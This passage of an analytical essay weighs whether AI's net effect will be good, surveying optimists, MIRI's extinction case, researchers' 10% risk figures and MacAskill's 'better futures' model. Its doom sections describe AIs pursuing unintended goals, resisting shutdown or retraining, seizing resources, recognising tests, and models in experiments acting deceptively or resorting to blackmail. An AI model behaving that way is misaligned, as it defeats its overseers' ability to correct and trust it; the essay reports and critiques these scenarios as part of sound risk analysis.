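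Amodei's remaining optimism rests partly on a belief that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute. *On the Adolescence of Technology* mocks this belief by comparing humanity to Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The criticism has some force, because only survivors have a record to look back on. Amodei also has better grounds for hope, such as the thousands of researchers working to understand and steer AI models.

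### Fast gains or slow adjustment?

Optimists disagree about how quickly AI will change the world, which matters a lot for whether their arguments are compatible. Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm stands to profit from AI, expects radical gains. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he predicted that AI would improve almost everything people care about and dismissed as a category error the idea that it would decide to kill humanity. Amodei also has a financial stake in AI. These stakes don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to give their confidence less weight than their arguments.

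In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. Researchers can invent better methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, and people have to change how they work. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories before it saved them much.

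They expect progress to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question claims that people are adopting AI at record speed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now two years old. Amodei wrote in 2026 that companies were adopting AI much faster than any previous technology, and that start-ups could replace established firms that were too slow. Both could be right about the past, since many people can start using a technology long before they use it for much of their work.

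Slow diffusion makes it easier to believe that societies will adapt, because workers and governments get decades to do so, but it also delays the benefits. An optimist can't simply combine Amodei's fast timetable for curing cancer with Narayanan and Kapoor's slow one for job losses. The benefits may even be delayed more than the job losses, because mistakes in medicine are dangerous and regulation is strict, whereas a firm can replace much of its office work without a regulator's approval. Amodei would reply that medical advances spread unusually well once they exist, but they still have to get through trials first.

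Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome for AI, and they expect downsides like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They don't claim that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms. Drawing that conclusion from their forecast requires the further premise that earlier technologies were good on balance.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, argues that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, past experience suggests its benefits will exceed its harms. He made this argument in the comments on *You will be OK*, his post to young people frightened by AI. He personally expects much more, predicting in a note added to the post on 1 January 2026 that AI will most likely improve the lives of the vast majority of people about as much as all the changes since pre-industrial times have. He says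 he wouldn't trust anyone who guaranteed how AI will turn out.

Some of his readers doubted that ordinary people would see these gains in time. One wrote that wages had taken up to a century to recover after some earlier disruptions. Another imagined each new AI model starting an industrial revolution before people had benefited from the last one, with investors putting all the gains into the next model. Barak replied that investors and the public have limited patience, and that voters today have far more influence than English factory workers did in the 1700s. He added that growth well above the usual 2% per person would let the United States afford Scandinavian levels of social services, though he admitted that American politics might not deliver them.

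By May 2026, Barak was urging students to adapt, in a post titled *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* (Barak, 2026). He says he wrote it after finding that many Harvard students weren't using coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. One reader called the post tone-deaf and perhaps dangerous. The advice is probably good for any individual student, but it is weak evidence that society as a whole will adapt, because if AI can do a whole job, students can't all protect their careers by getting better at using it.

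### From most technologies to this one

Suppose that every major technology so far has been good for humanity. We can use these technologies as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that gives us a starting probability for a new one. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is that after *n* successes in *n* cases, the chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 20 technologies and no failures, this is 21/22, or about 95%. Even a perfect record would therefore leave a chance of nearly 5% that AI turns out badly, before we consider any differences between AI and the earlier technologies.

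AI could differ greatly from earlier technologies. Unlike a printing press, it might be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move into, and it might pursue goals its owner never gave it. Barak, who expects AI to radically reshape society, concedes that the historical record is a weaker guide in that case. The record is most useful if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary, so it helps least with the extreme outcomes that could dominate the average.

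Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the differences are exaggerated. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they're right, AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and the historical argument is fairly strong. But the argument then depends on how controllable advanced AI will be, which we can't determine from the history of electricity.

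Cowen argues instead that people who spend a long time imagining what AI might do tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things work out. This bias seems real. But his further argument, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, is hasty. Each detailed story about how AI kills everyone may be very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is the sum over all such stories, including those nobody has thought of.

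Barak says the printing press weakened the state in Europe but strengthened it in China. If so, its effect depended heavily on the society that adopted it, so it is a less comforting precedent for AI than it looks. Barak thinks AI's effect will also depend on the society, and that an AI-enabled authoritarian government could produce very few winners and a vast majority of losers.

### From a likely good outcome to a good average

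Barak's prediction concerns the most likely outcome, and Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns the median. Both can be right even if the average over all outcomes is terrible. A reader of *You will be OK* made a practical version of this point by noting that people avoid smoking and wear seatbelts even though most smokers don't die of lung cancer and most drivers never have a fatal crash. Barak replied that he agreed people should take sensible precautions against very bad outcomes they have some control over, and that he only meant they shouldn't constantly dwell on them. This is reasonable advice for an anxious student, but a government or an AI company can't use it to decide how large a risk to accept on everyone's behalf.

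Optimists can point out that some extreme outcomes are good too. If AI could end most disease and double the human lifespan, leaving this out of the average would be as misleading as leaving out extinction. They are right, and this is the best reason to take Amodei's list of benefits seriously even if each item is unlikely. But he gives no probabilities for either extreme, and without them the list can't show that the average is positive.

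Amodei's statement that the odds are good doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes that people act decisively and carefully. In the same essay, he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures such as export controls on chips and judicious regulation. If people probably won't act carefully, the overall odds could be poor even if the odds would be good with careful action.

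Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He repeats that there is no stasis to preserve, and adds that AI could help with other existential risks. This argument could be strong, but it depends on how much AI reduces those risks and how much risk it adds, and Cowen estimates neither. Suppose that humanity faces a 4% risk of catastrophe without AI, and that AI halves this risk but adds a separate 5% risk. The total rises to about 7%. If AI adds only 1%, the total falls to about 3%, and developing AI is the safer choice.

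## The view that catastrophe is too likely for a positive verdict

Some people think AI adds far too much risk to make humanity safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that human extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Others put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 10% to 30%, and think this is enough to make the average outcome bad or to make it wrong to take the risk.

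If the chance of extinction is 90%, the expected value is negative unless the gain from avoiding extinction is more than nine times the loss from suffering it, which hardly anyone believes. At 10%, the AI researchers' median estimate, the expected value is negative only if the loss is more than nine times the gain. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore mainly have to defend their probability, while someone who argues from 10% also has to defend a view about how bad extinction would be.

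Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and Soares is its president. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The book's claim is also conditional. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's. A treaty that stopped development, or a much better science of how AI works, could therefore prevent the disaster without contradicting the claim. *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, endorses the claim but adds "probably" before "dies".

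### Training selects behaviour, not goals

Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing in physics that would keep machines below human ability. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI says it would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from how companies make AI. To make a modern model, engineers set up a network of billions of numbers and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" because engineers don't write the rules that the model follows.

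This procedure rewards what a model does, whatever the reason. One model might behave well because it pursues what its developers wanted, and another because it pursues something else that happened to earn the same scores. The developers might not be able to tell them apart until the models faced a situation that training hadn't covered.

Hardly anyone denies that training can go wrong in this way, but people disagree about how far a model's goals are likely to be from the intended ones and whether developers can find out in time. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* notes that many people in the industry expect a powerful superintelligence but disagree about whether they can get it to pursue beneficial goals. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes Anthropic experiments in which models behaved deceptively or resorted to blackmail. Because the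 researchers had set up situations that allowed this behaviour, the results show that it is possible but not how common it would be.

### From a strange goal to a dangerous one

Soares argues that an AI could achieve almost any goal, however strange, better by running more computers, and that if it didn't care about people, it would by default transform the world into a state they couldn't survive. On this argument, it would also have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would stop it from finishing what it is doing.

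MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, and that not knowing the specifics is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones.

This is right about most possible goals, but the goals that training is likely to produce are a very different set. Most possible strings of letters aren't sentences, yet models that learn from human writing routinely produce sentences. The argument works only if training is much worse at producing good goals than good grammar. It may be, since developers can check a sentence by reading it and can't check a goal that way. A goal can also be limited, and a system that aims to finish one report by Friday and then stop has little use for all the world's computers.

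### Would a superintelligence win?

Understanding AI argues that this is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case because they overestimate how much superhuman intelligence would transform the world and underestimate how easily people could stay in control. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, several experts discussed how software could kill 8.3 billion people.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, thinks a much smarter AI could trick a person into building and releasing a biological virus. Soares thinks it might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that this would work. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He adds that blueprints for chemical weapons are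 already on the internet, but that laws and supply chain controls have kept the weapons rare.

Xing's objection is strong against today's AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the hopes many optimists have for medicine. He says that if this kind of biology weren't so hard, drug design would be very easy. Amodei hopes AI will make drug design much easier, and an AI that could do a century of biology in a decade could presumably design a virus too. An optimist could reply that laboratories and regulators would help develop a cure but try to stop a weapon. This is a good reply, but it works only if people notice the weapon in time.

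Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's, had to enter on a USB drive. That supports her claim that such systems are hard to reach, but also shows that malicious software can reach them with human help.

Soares thinks these details don't matter. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons, using methods nobody can foresee. We can sometimes predict who will win without predicting how, as when a novice plays a chess champion. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas humans would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies, so the AI's greater intelligence would have to make up for a huge material disadvantage.

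People may give up much of this advantage voluntarily. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit working on AI risks, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that people hand more power to AI as it automates more of the economy. Soares imagines robots that build power stations, factories and more robots, until people can no longer turn the AI off. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling Optimus robots to consumers, and robots that build each other would be harder to produce. Such delays make extinction within ten years less likely, but they matter much less for AI's long-run effect.

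### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave nobody to learn from it. Adler, reviewing their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing on Mars. Tests only approximate the conditions there, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its engineers hadn't perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet.

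Optimists expect people to fix problems as they emerge, as they did with nuclear power and the Y2K bug. If AI improves gradually, each model gives developers some practice for the next. But that practice is less useful if models behave differently when tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, says in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that it has become routine for models to recognise when people are testing them.

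Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects at least one serious warning. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he predicts an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, such as an attack that causes a huge blackout or stops global payments for a week. He thinks people would recover, and that it might finally bring most world leaders to their senses. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some small failures come before a catastrophe, but such warnings help only if people change what they do in response.

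Irreversibility matters because people who survive a disaster can find its cause and make the next one less likely, but they can prevent extinction only with safeguards they thought of beforehand. If a technology has a constant 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the risk over 50 years is about 40%. The usual argument that societies will adapt is weaker for extinction risks, because societies adapted to earlier technologies by living through the harm.

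The risk of an irreversible catastrophe also gives people a reason to wait. Humanity can still build superintelligence after a five-year delay, but it can't undo a launch that kills everyone. Waiting would cause irreversible losses too, since many people whom AI might have saved would die during the delay, but humanity could still change its mind. Extinction would remove that ability, and a lasting concentration of power might as well.

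### Researchers who put the risk near 10%

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own figure. He added that there was no plan yet to align superintelligence. Both men said current models don't threaten extinction.

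The next day, the BBC asked Hinton about the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* describes a later interview in which he gave a higher figure for a broader event.

| Who | Figure | What it refers to | By when | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
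| MIRI's research leaders | Upward of 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | No date | The general argument above |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Personal view, no derivation |
| Hinton, to the BBC | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | "Nobody knows how to estimate it" |
| Hinton, to NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | No date | "Gut feeling" |
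| Coxon | None | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade | What he says AI developers believe |

News reports often blurred these differences. The Los Angeles Times' summary gave Hubinger's deadline as "this decade", which would shorten it from ten years to about four. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) described Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction in the coming decades, a much narrower event than catastrophic harm.

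Hubinger's 10% and MIRI's 90% are also closer than they look. His figure covers only ten years and presumably includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If he thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving by then and was the only source of the risk, his figure would imply a risk above 20% in cases where it arrives. The long-run risk could be higher still.

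None of these figures comes from a calculation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the same complaint about Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026).

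They are right that the figures have no statistical basis, but the same is true of Huang's own claim that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. The objection also applies to Hinton's remark, in 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Hinton can rule out 1%. He says he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, and 10% is fine for that purpose, but it is much too imprecise to decide whether the expected value is positive.

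People's financial interests are a weak guide to who is right. Hinton points out that Huang profits from selling more chips, while some cynics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. That suspicion is hard to apply to Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

Hinton argues that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is persuasive partly because a passenger can usually take another bus. Someone fleeing a fire might accept the same odds, so whether the risk is acceptable depends on the alternative. Hinton says he isn't a doomer. In Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he says that AI could bring a wonderful future, but also that we might have been better off never developing it. He is unsure whether the net effect will be positive, but he supports slowing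 down.

Coxon's objection is partly about who gets to decide. He calls the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that shouldn't start from "a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. Someone could agree that the gamble has a positive expected value and still think a few companies have no right to take it on everyone's behalf. Coxon also says people at Anthropic feel they must build superintelligence themselves because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. They can accept a frightening probability of catastrophe and keep working because they are comparing their own AI with a rival's.

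### Can anyone test these claims?

Khlaaf argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning some possible evidence could prove them wrong, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. People who predict extinction seem to break this rule when they say a superintelligence would use methods beyond human imagination. Xing calls such appeals "handwaving" and wants policy to rest on a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

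Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons why a detailed case is hard to make:

- If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it.
- A sufficiently convincing argument would probably lead people to act and so prevent the disaster.
- People who can think of a realistic route have good reason not to publish it.

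Nielsen accepts that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. When the physicists Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would work and why. But he notes that the idea that two lumps of metal could destroy a city would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics.

His reasons explain why the details would be missing if the danger were real, but the details would also be missing if there were no danger, so their absence is weak evidence either way. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares answer the criticism that they can't describe how everyone would die, but it is no reason to raise the probability to 90%.

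Khlaaf's objection is also stronger against some parts of the argument than others. Researchers can test whether training produces unintended goals and whether models resist correction, and if these problems became rarer as models grew more capable, the case for doom would weaken. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but policymakers still have to act on some estimate of the probability, and assuming it is zero until someone proves otherwise is also a guess.

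### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the book's case as a "daisy chain of thought experiments". One way to make this criticism precise is to give each step in the case a probability and multiply the probabilities together. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 80% |
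| It has goals its developers didn't intend | 60% |
| It therefore seizes resources and resists correction | 70% |
| It overcomes human resistance | 50% |
| Humanity dies out instead of recovering | 60% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of happening, but the chance that all five happen is only about 10%. To reach 90%, the steps would need an average probability of about 98%. That is a lot of confidence in five disputed claims, especially if Collier is right in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. But an average of 63% is enough for a 10% chance of extinction, so the objection is much stronger against MIRI's figure than against Hubinger's.

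Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because a critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each less than certainty. A good outcome also requires several steps: developers find a method of control that works, every leading company uses it, and nobody misuses the result catastrophically. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is only about half.

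The risk of disaster also grows with the number of separate routes to it. Hinton mentions biological viruses, cyberattacks and chaos AI could cause by talking to people, and says there are "countless other ways" AI could get rid of us. If three independent routes had chances of 5%, 4% and 3%, the chance of at least one happening would be about 11.5%.

But Hinton's routes are mostly different ways for the same hostile system to overcome human resistance, so they aren't independent. In the invented example, listing more of them could raise the probability of that step from 50% to at most 100%, and the total from 10% to about 20%, but it wouldn't make hostile goals more likely.

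Human misuse is more clearly a separate route to catastrophe. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He also worries that AI will speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that are cheap to follow and would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Misuse doesn't require an AI to have unintended goals, so someone who thinks alignment is easy has little reason to think it less likely. Better alignment could even increase the danger by making AI more reliable for people who want to do harm.

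## The view that survival settles only a small part of the value

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that futures in which people survive and prosper could still differ in value by enormous factors, whereas people arguing about extinction usually treat survival as a single outcome with a single value. If he is right, the distribution of outcomes has a fat upper tail, and someone who knew only that humanity had survived would know little about how well things had gone.

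### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill and his co-authors score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future scores 0.1 if getting it for certain is just as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A future that is wonderful by today's standards can therefore score close to 0.

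*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and *F* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. The table starts from *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which are close to MacAskill's views.

| | *S* | *F* | Expected value | Gain |
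|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Better surviving futures | 80% | 15% | 0.12 | +0.04 |

Raising *F* to 12.5% adds as much value as making survival certain, and raising it to 15% adds twice as much. If every surviving future were as good as the best feasible one, the gain would be 0.72, or 36 times the gain from certain survival.

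This comparison depends on survival being fairly likely. Certain survival adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, while perfect futures add *S* × (1 − *F*), so perfect futures add more when *S* is larger than *F*. MIRI's research leaders think humanity's chance of survival is about 10% or less unless governments act. If *S* and *F* are both 10%, the starting value is 0.01. Certain survival would add 0.09, while raising *F* to 15% would add 0.005. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate can agree with MacAskill about *F* and still put preventing extinction first.

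MacAskill and Trammell also argue that worlds in need of rescue tend to be worse. In their example, humanity is equally likely to be in a well-run world, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or a badly run one, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. A world where somebody averts a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its expected *F* is 1.9%, compared with 10% before that is known. Removing all the risk would therefore add about 0.004 to the expected value, instead of the 0.02 it would add if risk and *F* were unrelated.

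These scores don't show whether AI's net effect is positive, because zero on this scale is extinction, not a world without AI. Suppose fast development gives an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, and slower development gives the same *S* but an *F* of 12%. Fast development scores 0.08 and slower development 0.096, so going fast does harm compared with going slower, even though both are far better than extinction.

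The size of a problem also doesn't determine how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is about as high a priority as preventing catastrophe. His suggestions include giving AI systems good values, making sure people can correct those systems, and stopping small groups from seizing power.

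### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a future they call common-sense utopia, where nothing is obviously missing. A hundred billion happy people are alive at any time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining, nature has recovered, and animals barely suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a serious flaw might not bother anyone living there. People might own digital minds as they own software now, and even if those minds didn't suffer, their lives could be much worse than they might have been. If society gave digital minds the vote instead, they could soon outnumber humans and control almost everything, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are especially important. There may be no policy that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

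People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only good and bad experiences matter, while others also value knowledge and friendship. Both would want to cure malaria today, but a civilisation that could design new minds might have to choose between the two views. Hedonists would consider a galaxy of machines in permanent bliss close to perfect, while the others would consider it nearly worthless.

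History gives some support to the idea that people overlook large moral errors. Many societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and most of their members saw nothing wrong with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may well outweigh most or all of the recent gains in human wellbeing.

They use a toy model to show how a few flaws could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness and freedom, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand have a value of at least 0.48.

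The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a future's value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, the average score would be 0.5. The factors also may not be independent. If a single thing, such as the wisdom of whoever holds power, set all five at the same level, the average score using the product would be 1/6, more than five times the average with independent factors.

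*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes two further objections. The first, which is correct and important, is that the model leaves out negative values, although it is easy to imagine futures worse than nothing. The second is that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make survival almost irrelevant by comparison. But adding factors also lowers the value of the best feasible future, since hardly any future does well on a hundred things at once. The average future is worth about 5% of the one at the 99.99th percentile with five factors, and about 10% with a hundred.

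### Does value keep growing with resources?

On a linear view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. How the resources are used matters too. If the best use of matter and energy is far better than nearly all the others, a future can achieve most of the possible value only if most resources go to almost exactly that use.

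The evidence that uses differ this much is thin. In one cited survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. Human experiences seem to vary a lot, but that is weak evidence about how much experiences would vary in minds nobody has built.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which many people will find absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that ranking the gamble higher doesn't oblige anyone to take it, since it could be wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf. Another response is to put an upper limit on value, but they argue that a "mostly great" future is still a narrow target under most such limits. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

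| Limit on value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| None (linear) | Nearly all reachable resources, put to nearly the best use |
| On the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's share is too small for the limit to matter |
| On humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| On humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad things from good | Enough good to outweigh the bad |

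The third row is surprisingly strict. Suppose one star system of good things gets halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of bad things gets halfway to a lower limit of equal size. A civilisation with 10²² stars can easily reach the upper limit, but it can't then offset anything bad by adding more good, so a single bad star system removes half of the achievable value.

The fourth row is much easier to satisfy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has strange results. A future with a million galaxies of terrible things and just enough good things to cancel them out is no better than extinction, but under this row, adding common-sense utopia around one more star would make it mostly great.

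They conclude that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great. However, someone who finds the implications of linear views worse than those of the fourth row could reasonably disagree. Many people will be unsure, and there is no agreed way to average over moral views. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a linear view and two limited ones, and common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. The simple average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia would be mostly great.

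Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. They compare two options to show how much the choice of method matters. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging ranks the ambitious option far below extinction, but another method they discuss ranks it far above the cautious option. Estimates of *F* therefore depend partly on a problem in moral theory that evidence about AI could not settle.

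### Will later people agree on what is good?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, but engineers routinely build aircraft. Later generations might reach a near-best future in the same way if they agreed on what was good and cared enough to pursue it.

People with very different worldviews already agree that health and wealth are good, and superintelligent advisers could correct many of their factual mistakes. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreeing on them is weak evidence of shared goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

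Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people today judge it by their own values. Some of it happened because mistreated groups organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

Convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths, though people may find them too strange or demanding to act on. If there are none, it's hard to see why people with different starting points should end up with the same detailed view.

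Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that great wealth would make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves. They estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

They put more hope in trade. Most people might want common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority might want to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the minority took the other galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they cared about. This deal works because the majority has little use for the other galaxies. It wouldn't work for two groups with linear views and different ideas of the best use, since both would want every galaxy. Trade is also less likely to help if AI lets a few people seize power, since there might then be nobody to bargain for the best moral view.

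MacAskill used to put *F* below 1%. He raised it towards 10% because of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer study. Like Hinton's 10% for extinction, this range rests on judgement rather than calculation. But his comparison with survival doesn't need a precise figure, because if *S* is 80%, there is more to gain from improving the future than from guaranteeing survival as long as *F* is below 80%.

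### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". The *S* × *F* model counts such futures as survival, so they lower *F* and could make it negative. If 95% of surviving futures scored +0.10 and 5% scored −2, *F* would be −0.005, and a higher chance of survival would lower the expected value. Preventing the futures that score −2 would be a much better response than giving up on survival, and would raise *F* to about 0.1.

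Indifference could lead to such a future. People let tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year because it makes food cheap, and owners of digital minds might let them suffer for similar reasons. Extortion could also lead there, if a group that doesn't care about suffering threatens to create a lot of it unless a group that does care gives up resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

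There are also reasons to think these futures unlikely. Few people want suffering for its own sake, and MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. If treating digital minds well is cheap, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it.

Even rare suffering could matter a great deal, depending on how much weight it gets. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. Suppose that 1% of resources produce the worst possible suffering and the other 99% produce the best possible goods. With a weight of 10, the total is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, which is still excellent. But if people achieve only about a tenth of the possible good, as MacAskill expects, the suffering cancels out the good and the total is about zero (0.099 − 0.10).

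His pessimism about *F* is therefore a reason to worry more about s-risks. He suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce, but says he is far from certain. But the calculation assumes that suffering is as intense as the resources allow, which is plausible if someone carries out a threat and much less so if people are merely careless.

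### Future people and artificial minds

The largest numbers in this argument depend on counting people who don't yet exist. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that the far future's astronomical scale most plausibly comes from the number of individuals who might live in it. Someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper, can mostly ignore distant galaxies. Surviving futures would still differ in value, since people could live under a dictatorship or in freedom, and for 40 more years or 1,400. But 1,400 years is only 35 times as long as 40, a tiny difference compared with a factor of 20 billion.

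Counting each artificial mind for less than a human makes little difference if there are far more of them. If each counted for a hundredth of a person and there were a million for every human, together they would still matter 10,000 times as much as all humans. Someone who gives artificial minds no weight avoids this result and has no reason to worry about their suffering, but still has reason to care what they do, because they could end up controlling the resources that humans need.

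### Are the stakes astronomical?

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that common calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. His objections apply even if every future person counts fully. He thinks the calculations use total risk over a very long time when they should use the risk in each period, and that they leave out the risks later generations will face and how the size of the population might change.

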